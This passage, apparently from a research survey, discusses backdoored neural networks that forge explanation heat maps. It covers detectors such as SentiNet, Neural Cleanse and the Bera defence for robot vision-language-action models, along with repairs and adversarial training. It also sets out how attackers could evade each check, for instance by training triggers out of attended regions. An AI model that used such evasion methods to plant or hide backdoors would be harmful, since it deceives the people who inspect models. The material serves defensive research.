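Noppel and colleagues conclude that common white-box explanations are unsuitable both for automatic detection and for quick inspection by a human analyst. Their results for SentiNet and Februus support the claim about automatic detection, but their only evidence for the claim about human analysts is example pictures.

There is little other evidence about people. Schneider and colleagues misled crowd workers, but those workers were judging film reviews rather than heat maps of images. Hahnemann and colleagues had annotators judge only whether a map resembled the attacker's target, not whether they would have trusted it.

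A forged explanation map is most dangerous when the analyst can't spot the model's error by looking at the input, as with a program's code or a difficult X-ray. A useful study would give analysts such inputs with a genuine map, a forged map or no map, and count how many wrong predictions each group catches. Forged maps would be harmful, rather than just unhelpful, if analysts who saw them caught fewer errors than analysts who saw no map.

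People also can't inspect every input, so a program has to select some for them. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger. At SentiNet's false-alarm rate of 0.3% for faces, an analyst would see about 30 false alarms for each real attack. At the ImageNet rate of 4.8%, there would be about 480. An analyst who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms is likely to dismiss a real attack too, even if its map is genuine.

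### What screening can still do

Despite the 2023 result, screening can still work because many attackers won't try to manipulate explanations. Attackers who only poison training data have so far had little success in forging white-box maps, and those who only show a sticker to an honestly trained model can't change its parameters. SentiNet detected 98.5% of successful adversarial patches used against honestly trained models. Screening is therefore most useful to defenders who trained the model themselves and least useful to those who downloaded it from a stranger.

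How much a pass should reassure the defender also depends on how many attackers disguise their triggers. If a detector catches 99% of ordinary triggers and every attacker uses one, a pass cuts the odds that an input is attacked to about a hundredth of their previous value. If a third of attackers disguise their triggers well enough that the inputs look clean, an attacked input passes with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.01 \approx 0.34$, so a pass cuts the odds only to about a third. An alarm is worth investigating in either case.

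Another response is to keep SentiNet's check on predictions but stop using a map to choose which region to test. On a CIFAR-10 image, a defender could cover an 8 × 8 pixel window, slide it across the image in steps of four pixels, and check the prediction at each of the 49 positions. Any 4 × 4 patch lies completely inside at least one of these windows. If the trigger is in the bottom-right corner, only one window overlaps it, and covering that window should change the prediction from "automobile" back to "dog", whatever the Grad-CAM map shows.

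Covering the dog's head might also change the prediction, so the defender would still need SentiNet's pasting test to find out which region makes the model predict the same class when pasted onto other images. Testing all 49 regions on 100 images takes 4,900 predictions per input, which is slow but needs no heat map. An attacker could add a second copy of the trigger so that covering one copy doesn't change the prediction, but the pasting test would still detect each copy. Neither test would detect triggers that cover the whole image. A trigger that works only on certain classes would be hard to detect by pasting, because it would not affect the predictions for most of the test images.

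### Screening a robot's camera images

Developers of new systems still rely on the idea that a trigger attracts attention. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. In the paper's experiments, poisoned training data taught a robot to make an unsafe movement, such as hitting a teddy bear, when an object like a checkerboard was in view.

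Li and colleagues found that the trigger hardly affects attention in the early layers of a vision transformer but attracts it strongly in the deeper ones. Their defence, Bera, uses this to find suspicious tokens, the pieces into which the model divides an image. It first describes normal tokens by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, estimated from runs in which the robot did its task correctly. For each token $b$ of a new image, it computes

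$$s = (b - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b - \mu)$$

and marks the token as an outlier if $s$ is above a threshold. Separately, it sorts the tokens into six groups and selects the group that receives the most attention in the middle and late layers. Bera masks only tokens that are both outliers and in that group, and a decoder fills in the gaps before the robot acts on the image.

Across two models and four tasks, the share of triggered inputs that caused the unsafe movement fell from 90–97% to 3–13%. Success on clean inputs fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, or one trial in 30. With one of the models, the robot performed the correct action on only 74% of triggered inputs on average, so some attacks that no longer caused the unsafe movement still stopped the robot from doing its task. A red bottle cap trigger was harder to remove than a checkerboard trigger because it looked natural in the scene.

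The attention check mattered less than the outlier check. Li and colleagues combined safety and normal performance into a score out of 100, and the full system averaged 87.5. Replacing the attention check with a random choice of tokens lowered the average to 78.8, while replacing the outlier check lowered it to 57.5.

They did not test an attacker who trains the model to hide the trigger from Bera. Bera erases part of an image only when its checks agree, which protects normal parts of the image but also means that such an attacker has to fool only one check. It would be enough to keep the trigger's tokens out of the most-attended group, however unusual they looked. The attacker could try to do this by adding a term to the training loss, much as Noppel and colleagues did for Grad-CAM. Karayalçin and colleagues note that researchers have already designed attacks to avoid the earlier attention-based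 detectors for vision transformers.

### Backdoored models as tests of explanation methods

Backdoors also help researchers evaluate explanations. Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relied on in an ordinary photograph, so it is hard to check whether a heat map is right. If researchers plant a trigger themselves, they know that adding it changes the prediction and removing it restores the original. A method meant to show what the prediction depends on should therefore mark the trigger.

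The test has to include a model with no backdoor, shown the same patch, because a method might highlight the patch just for its sharp edges. Noppel and colleagues saw signs of this when they added small coloured symbols to images. The symbols distorted the Simple Gradients and Relevance-CAM maps of the original model, which had no backdoor, and in some cases the methods highlighted the symbols themselves. Grad-CAM maps did not change noticeably. A method's highlighting of the patch can count as evidence that it found the backdoor only to the extent that it is stronger for the backdoored model than for the one without a backdoor.

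A known trigger can also test methods that look inside a network instead of producing a heat map. Karayalçin and colleagues compared the internal activations of vision transformers on clean images and on triggered copies of the same images. The average difference at a layer $l$ gives a direction that should represent the trigger:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(x_{T,j}^l - x_j^l\big)$$

where $x_j^l$ and $x_{T,j}^l$ are the activations for the clean and triggered versions of image $j$. They then checked whether the direction actually controls the backdoor. Adding it to the activations of clean images sent 94% of them to the target class, averaged over 33 models. Removing it from the models' weights reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 7% and hardly affected clean accuracy. A highlighted region can be convincing and wrong, but these interventions show that the direction influences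 the prediction.

A screening method that detects one kind of trigger may not detect another. Karayalçin and colleagues found that patches and subtle distributed triggers behave differently inside the network. A high score on white squares is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would detect a photo filter used as a trigger.

Finding ordinary triggers also doesn't show that a method can withstand an attacker. An ordinary backdoor isn't trained to change the heat map, so the test measures how the method performs when nobody is trying to manipulate its output. To be secure, the method would have to mark the trigger for every set of model parameters an attacker could produce. In the SentiNet experiment, Grad-CAM found the triggers of ordinary backdoors but failed when the backdoor was trained to manipulate the heat map, on the same dataset and with the same kind of trigger.

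Requiring stable explanations wouldn't close this gap. Noppel and Wressnegger describe definitions of robustness that require similar inputs to have similar maps, often only if the model gives them the same class. The condition allows for the fact that "why is this a cat?" and "why is this a dog?" may need different answers. A fully disguised trigger changes the class, so definitions with this condition don't restrict the triggered input's map. Without the condition, the disguised model would still do well, because its map barely changes when the trigger appears.

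Disguised backdoors would make a better test of explanation methods. Researchers still know where the trigger is and can confirm its effect by covering it, but the model has been trained to keep the trigger out of the explanation map. A model trained to fool Grad-CAM is a hard test only for Grad-CAM and closely related methods, so researchers would have to train new models against each method they want to evaluate.

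## Defences and what each of them stops

Most proposed defences are meant to keep heat maps stable, so that a small change to an input can't cause a large change in its map. In *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger compared published definitions of this stability and found that researchers use the same phrase for different requirements.

### What it means for an explanation to be robust

Noppel and Wressnegger write each definition as a rule about pairs of inputs, $x$ and an altered version $\hat{x}$. A restriction selects the pairs that the rule covers, and a constraint limits how much the heat maps for $x$ and $\hat{x}$ may differ.

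| Part of the rule | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Local vicinity | $d(x, \hat{x}) \le \delta$ |
| Restriction | Classification equivalence | The model gives both inputs the same class |
| Constraint | Explanation equivalence | $h(x) = h(\hat{x})$ |
| Constraint | Explanation similarity | $d(h(x), h(\hat{x})) \le \epsilon$ |
| Constraint | Lipschitz continuity | $d(h(x), h(\hat{x})) \le K\, d(x, \hat{x})$ |

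Here $d$ is a distance, and the defender chooses the limits δ, ε and $K$. A rule can use both restrictions, either one or neither, and combining these four options with the three constraints gives twelve notions of robustness.

Some of these notions imply others. Suppose Lipschitz continuity holds with $K = 2$ for all inputs at most 0.03 apart. The maps of any two such inputs then differ by at most 0.06, so explanation similarity holds with ε = 0.06. Similarity doesn't imply Lipschitz continuity, because it allows the map to jump by 0.06 between two almost identical inputs. The strictest notions are useless in practice because, for example, requiring equal maps for all inputs in a class leaves the method with only one explanation per class.

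A defender may want a guarantee for one input or for all inputs. A guarantee for one input doesn't easily extend to all of them, because the distance δ over which the map stays stable varies between inputs. In a two-class example from Noppel's dissertation, no single δ above zero works for every input.

Proofs of robustness exist mainly for gradient maps. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where its output is linear in the input, so the gradient is constant within each region. A defender can estimate the largest ball around an input that fits inside its region, and the Simple Gradients map can't change anywhere in that ball. Randomized smoothing averages over noisy copies of the input and guarantees, with high probability, a minimum overlap between the most important features before and after an attack. Noppel and Wressnegger list guarantees for other kinds of explanation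 methods as an open problem.

These guarantees offer little protection against triggers. Experiments on adversarial examples typically limit the change in each colour value to 8 of 255 levels. A model could be stable within that limit and still contain an explanation backdoor, because a trigger such as a white patch can change a dark pixel by nearly all 255 levels.

### Why no single requirement stops every attack

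Even a requirement that covered the trigger could stop one attack and help another. Suppose a defender requires the maps of all nearby inputs to differ by at most 0.05. An attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the model predicts "automobile" while the map changes by only 0.02. This meets the requirement, and the attacker has the normal-looking map needed for an explanation-preserving attack.

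The defender could add a rule that the map must change by at least 0.2 whenever the predicted class changes. The two maps in the example would then have to differ by at most 0.05 and by at least 0.2, which is impossible. Both rules can hold around this photograph only if no nearby input has a different class. If features can vary continuously, the rules can't both hold for all inputs, because any classifier that uses more than one class has inputs arbitrarily close to each other that it classifies differently.

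The defender could avoid the contradiction by requiring similar maps only for inputs of the same class, but this rule doesn't limit how a dual attack can change the map, because a dual attack also changes the class. The table follows Noppel and Wressnegger's analysis and assumes that the attacked input is close enough to the original for the rule to apply.

| Requirement | Prediction-preserving attack | Explanation-preserving attack | Dual attack |
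|---|---|---|---|
| Similar maps within a class | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Similar maps for all nearby inputs | Stops it | Helps the attacker | Stops it |
| Different maps when the class changes | No effect | Stops it | Can help the attacker |

The last entry applies to a dual attacker who only wants the map to differ as much as possible from the original. A defender therefore has to decide which attack to expect before choosing what to require of the explanations.

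### Detectors for ordinary backdoors

Most detectors for ordinary backdoors ignore explanations, so they don't need stable heat maps. Fang and Choromanska tried several on their prediction-preserving models and report that none provided a successful defence. According to Noppel, they tested Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, spectral signatures and fine-pruning.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class:

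$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x L_{CE}\big((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,\; t;\tilde\theta\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ sets the patch's position and size, and $p$ holds its pixels. In a model with an ordinary backdoor, a patch of 16 pixels might be enough to make the model predict "automobile" while every other class needs hundreds, and this difference reveals the backdoor. A prediction-preserving trigger doesn't change the predicted class, so the search has no unusually small patch to find.

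Activation clustering and spectral signatures search the training data for a group of images that share a label but produce unusual activations inside the network. With an ordinary backdoor, the images labelled "automobile" include dogs with a patch, which stand out from the cars. In a prediction-preserving attack, the triggered dogs keep the label "dog", so they are much harder to separate from the other dogs. Both methods also need the poisoned training images, which someone selling a finished model has no reason to hand over.

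Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor by deleting neurons that are inactive on clean images and then briefly training the model on clean data. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger expected such techniques to remove explanation backdoors, but were unsure about backdoors that leave the prediction unchanged. In the 2026 dissertation, Noppel considers the question open for all explanation backdoors, because pruning assumes that a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger, and explanation backdoors may not have such neurons.

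Dual and explanation-preserving attacks should be easier for Neural Cleanse to detect, because they still force a class. They defeated SentiNet and Februus by manipulating the heat map, which Neural Cleanse doesn't use. Noppel and Wressnegger strongly assume that detectors like this would work on explanation backdoors, but they present it as a question for research. Neural Cleanse searches for small patches, so it could still miss a trigger such as a photo filter, which changes every pixel.

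A defender could adapt the search to explanations by looking for a small patch that makes the heat maps of many images look alike. This might reveal a fixed target such as the square even when the predictions stay the same. It would miss a trigger that keeps each image's normal map, but that kind of trigger forces a class, so the original search could find it. The defender would have to run the new search with the explanation method the backdoor targets, since a backdoor aimed at Grad-CAM may not affect other maps in the same way.

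Another option is to clean every input without looking for a trigger. A generative model, such as an autoencoder or a diffusion model, redraws the whole picture to try to remove whatever the attacker added. Noppel expects this to work against explanation-aware attacks as long as the cleaning doesn't rely on explanations. The supporting evidence comes from adversarial examples, where forging the explanation takes at least as large a perturbation as changing only the prediction. This is weak evidence that cleaning would remove a solid patch, which a generative model might treat as part of the scene and reproduce.

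### Comparing several explanation methods

A defender can also compute heat maps for the same input with several methods, because a backdoor trained against one method may not work against others, as with Simple Gradients and Grad-CAM. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) describes a proposal by Rieger and Hansen to combine the maps from several methods into one.

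Suppose three explanation methods each give the trigger an importance of 1 in an ordinary backdoored model, and an attacker designs the backdoor so that one method's map shows a harmless region instead. In the average of the three maps, the trigger scores 0.67 and the harmless region 0.33, so the analyst still sees the trigger. If the same backdoor alters two of the maps this way, the trigger scores 0.33 and the harmless region 0.67.

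This can happen without extra work by the attacker when two methods are closely related. Noppel found substantial transfer between Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which build their maps from the same activation grids. The methods in the group also have to be good at finding triggers. Plain gradients barely highlight the patch even in an ordinary backdoored model, so adding them to Grad-CAM helps little if the attacker has forged the Grad-CAM map.

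The attacker can also train against all the explanation methods at once, as Fang and Choromanska's joint attack showed. Noppel trained a "mixed" attack on three methods. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence if the attacker could guess which ones the defender would use.

Noppel suggests choosing the explanation method or its settings at random. If the attacker has prepared for three of ten unrelated methods, a random choice avoids all three 70% of the time. Over five triggered inputs, with a new choice for each, the chance of picking one of the three every time is about 0.2%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that no backdoor transfers between methods and that each of the other seven methods would reveal the trigger.

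### Adding noise to the explanation

SmoothGrad helps against adversarial examples because the added noise disturbs their faint perturbations. Noppel tested it on a dual attack aimed at Simple Gradients, using 50 noisy copies of each image, with a noise standard deviation of 20% of the brightness range. Smoothing increased the distance between the forged maps and their target by 0.112 in MSE and 0.094 in DSSIM. For the square, the unsmoothed errors were 0.031 and 0.068, so the smoothed maps would still resemble the target closely.

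The weak effect is unsurprising because the difference between the trigger's black border and its white centre is five times the standard deviation of the noise. A network can still recognise the trigger in most of the noisy copies, so most of the maps in the average are forged.

Noppel then trained new backdoors against SmoothGrad itself. The table shows the models trained with MSE.

| Attack | Accuracy, clean | Map dissimilarity, clean | Accuracy or attack success, triggered | Map dissimilarity, triggered |
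|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | 89.7% | 0.182 | 89.7% accuracy | 0.011 |
| Dual | 90.0% | 0.179 | 100% success | 0.011 |
| Explanation-preserving | 89.2% | 0.166 | 100% success | 0.166 |

Noppel concludes that smoothing leaves the attack as effective as before. Prediction-preserving attacks do better than they did against plain gradients, where accuracy on triggered images was eight points lower and the error was more than ten times as large. Smoothing may help the attacker because the averaged map no longer consists of isolated bright points and can show a continuous region more easily. In the explanation-preserving attack, the error is the same with and without the trigger, so on average the trigger does not make the map look less normal. The attack does reduce clean accuracy, by about two to three points compared with the untouched network.

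A defender can smooth the model by replacing its ReLUs with softplus. Kadir and colleagues attacked models trained with softplus at β = 5, and all three kinds of explanation backdoor still worked. For Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, the median rank correlation between the attacked maps and the original ones was below 0.3.

### Other changes to the explanation method

Tangent space projection removes the parts of a gradient that point in directions in which real data never varies. Suppose two features are always equal in real data, and an attacker changes a model from $f = x_1$ to

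$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on all real inputs, so the predictions don't change, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to $(1-c, c)$, which is (−4, 5) for $c = 5$. Real inputs vary only in the direction (1, 1). Projecting the gradient onto that direction gives (0.5, 0.5) for every value of $c$, which removes the attacker's change from the explanation.

According to Noppel, the method should in principle also work against manipulated models, because the projection depends only on the data. But it wouldn't stop every trigger. In the three-input model with the triangle wave, the trigger added a steep slope along $x_2$. If $x_2$ varies independently in real data, the projection keeps that slope and does not remove the forged map.

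In 2020, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani proposed training the explanation method itself on attacks. According to Noppel's summary, their method explains a black-box model with a simpler surrogate, as LIME does, but uses adversarial training so that the surrogate also imitates the model on unusual inputs. This should make it harder to manipulate the explanation by altering an input. The method would probably not stop Makrut, the attack on LIME, because Makrut changes the probabilities that the surrogate imitates.

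### Repairing a backdoored model

Noppel knows of only one attempt to clean explanation manipulations out of a model, the defence by Kadir and colleagues. It replaces the batch normalization layers, which many convolutional networks use to keep their activations in a similar range. When the finished model is in use, such a layer turns an activation $z$ into

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

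The mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ are averages collected during training, and the network learns γ and β. Kadir and colleagues drop γ and β and replace $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ with the mean and variance of the current inputs. This requires no further training.

Kadir and colleagues compared 36 attacked models with the originals, layer by layer. When the attacker could change γ and β, the other weights stayed closer to their original values than when γ and β were fixed or the layers containing them were missing. The researchers concluded that part of the attack is stored in γ and β.

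The new layers also limit how strongly a trigger can stand out. If a channel has 64 cells and the model processes one image at a time, no cell can end up more than $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$ standard deviations above the mean, however strongly it responds to the trigger.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for backdoors trained with MSE. The map error is the distance between the map of a triggered image and the original model's map, so a successful repair should make it small.

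| Attack | Method attacked | Map error before | Map error after | Attack success after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Simple Gradients | 0.13 | 0.03 | – | 73% |
| Prediction-preserving | Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.05 | – | 85% |
| Prediction-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | 86% |
| Dual | Simple Gradients | 0.21 | 0.03 | 4% | 75% |
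| Dual | Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1% | 84% |
| Dual | Relevance-CAM | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1% | 85% |
| Explanation-preserving | Simple Gradients | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3% | 41% |
| Explanation-preserving | Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0% | 83% |
| Explanation-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1% | 89% |

For the two CAM methods, the defence removed both the forced class and the forged map. On traffic signs, it reduced the success rate of all dual and explanation-preserving backdoors aimed at these methods from 100% to zero, and the defended models classified 94–95% of triggered signs correctly.

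The repair was much less reliable for backdoors aimed at Simple Gradients. The map errors of 0.03 are weak evidence of success, because even unrelated gradient maps can have a small error. On models trained with DSSIM, the dissimilarity fell only from 0.50 to about 0.40. On traffic signs, one explanation-preserving backdoor still succeeded 57% of the time after the repair, and in a prediction-preserving case accuracy on triggered signs fell from 80% to 10%.

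Kadir and colleagues report that the prediction-preserving models' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at 91%. That is surprisingly good, since the later layers had learned to work with the values of γ and β that the defence removes. They recommend processing more than five images at once for the best results, though in one test the defence also worked on single images. The mix of images could also matter, because a single triggered image among many clean ones hardly affects the shared mean, so the layers would suppress its trigger less than if every image carried one.

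An attacker who expects this defence might avoid storing any of the backdoor in γ and β. Kadir and colleagues showed that such backdoors are possible. Dual and explanation-preserving attacks succeeded 100% of the time on networks without the layers, and 86–100% of the time on networks with fixed γ and β. They argue that an attacker who changes only the other weights of a normal network would lose too much accuracy on clean data. But the attacker could put the replacement layers into the network before fine-tuning and train the backdoor to work with them. Noppel considers it an open question whether the defence would work against an attacker who anticipates it.

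### Adversarial training

Hahnemann and colleagues made the largest comparison of defences, but they studied altered inputs rather than backdoored models. They tested nine ways of training a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 to resist adversarial examples that forge its Grad-CAM maps.

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly:

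$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le 0.031} L_{CE}(\hat{x}, y;\theta)\Big]$$

PGD-AT is the basic version. TRADES trains on the clean image and penalises any difference between its prediction and that of the attacked copy, and MART gives this penalty more weight when the model is unsure of the correct class. None of the three uses heat maps. Hahnemann and colleagues extended each one by training on attacks that also target the map and by adding a penalty such as

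$$\lambda\,\text{MSE}\big(h(\hat{x};\theta),\, h(x;\theta_{\text{orig}})\big)$$

which keeps the attacked image's map close to the original model's map of the clean image. The extended versions are X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART.

The other three defences came from earlier work on explanations. RAR penalises differences between the clean and attacked maps but does not use the original model's maps, so a model could avoid the penalty by giving every image the same map. ATEX and CRC also stabilise explanations, but they train on perturbations that are not worst-case attacks.

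The attacker had full access to each defended model, tuned the attack for it and took 500 steps per image. The table shows attacks with the square as the target explanation. A map counts as fooled if its MSE to the square is below 0.084. The extended versions and RAR have two clean accuracy values, with the one for the dual attack first, because Hahnemann and colleagues trained separate models against each attack.

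| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under dual attack | Maps fooled, dual | Maps fooled, prediction-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 35.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 31.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| MART | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| X-PGD-AT | 77.8% / 71.0% | 26.0% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| X-TRADES | 81.4% / 88.1% | 29.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| X-MART | 80.4% / 83.5% | 29.5% | 0% | 69.2% |
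| RAR | 82.1% / 87.1% | 28.5% | 0% | 98.3% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 31.1% | 38.4% |

Ordinary adversarial training almost completely prevented the attacker from producing the square, although it didn't use heat maps. It took 91–96 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with about 600 for the extended versions. Hahnemann and colleagues don't know why it works so well. One possibility is that it makes the network's internal activations less sensitive to small changes in the image, which would also stabilise the Grad-CAM maps built from them.

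The dedicated methods did worst against prediction-preserving attacks. X-PGD-AT and RAR prevented almost no forged maps, but this may reflect the training settings more than the idea, because Hahnemann and colleagues found no satisfactory settings for most of the extended methods in this case. X-TRADES is an exception to their conclusion that ordinary training is superior. It stopped 99.8% of these forgeries and kept clean accuracy at 88.1%, about eight points above TRADES. But when the attacker also changed the prediction, the same model's accuracy fell to 3%.

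A defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's target explanation. Models trained against maps that highlight the left half of the image also resisted attacks aimed at the right half, and vice versa, with fooling rates of at most 1%.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. Hahnemann and colleagues report a loss of 5–22 percentage points in their abstract, though their detailed results start at about 4. For the three ordinary versions, the loss was 12–17 points, so a model that had made 8 errors per 100 clean images would make 20–25.

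The ordinary versions were much less effective against explanation-preserving attacks. Accuracy fell to 31–38%, so the attack caused new errors on at least 37–49 of every 100 images. The maps of the attacked images differed from the clean ones by an MSE of only about 0.017, half as much as when the attacker ignored the map. The robustness notions conflict in practice here, because the same stability that prevents the square also keeps the map looking normal after the prediction has changed.

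A defender who receives a model that already has an explanation backdoor can use adversarial training only by training the model further. Further training on clean images might weaken the backdoor, but perturbations of 8 brightness levels look nothing like a white patch, so the training doesn't directly correct the model's response to the trigger.

Adversarial training may be more useful against composite attacks, because the victim controls the training in those attacks. The poisoned images would probably still plant the ordinary backdoor, but the attacker might no longer be able to keep the patch out of the Grad-CAM map.
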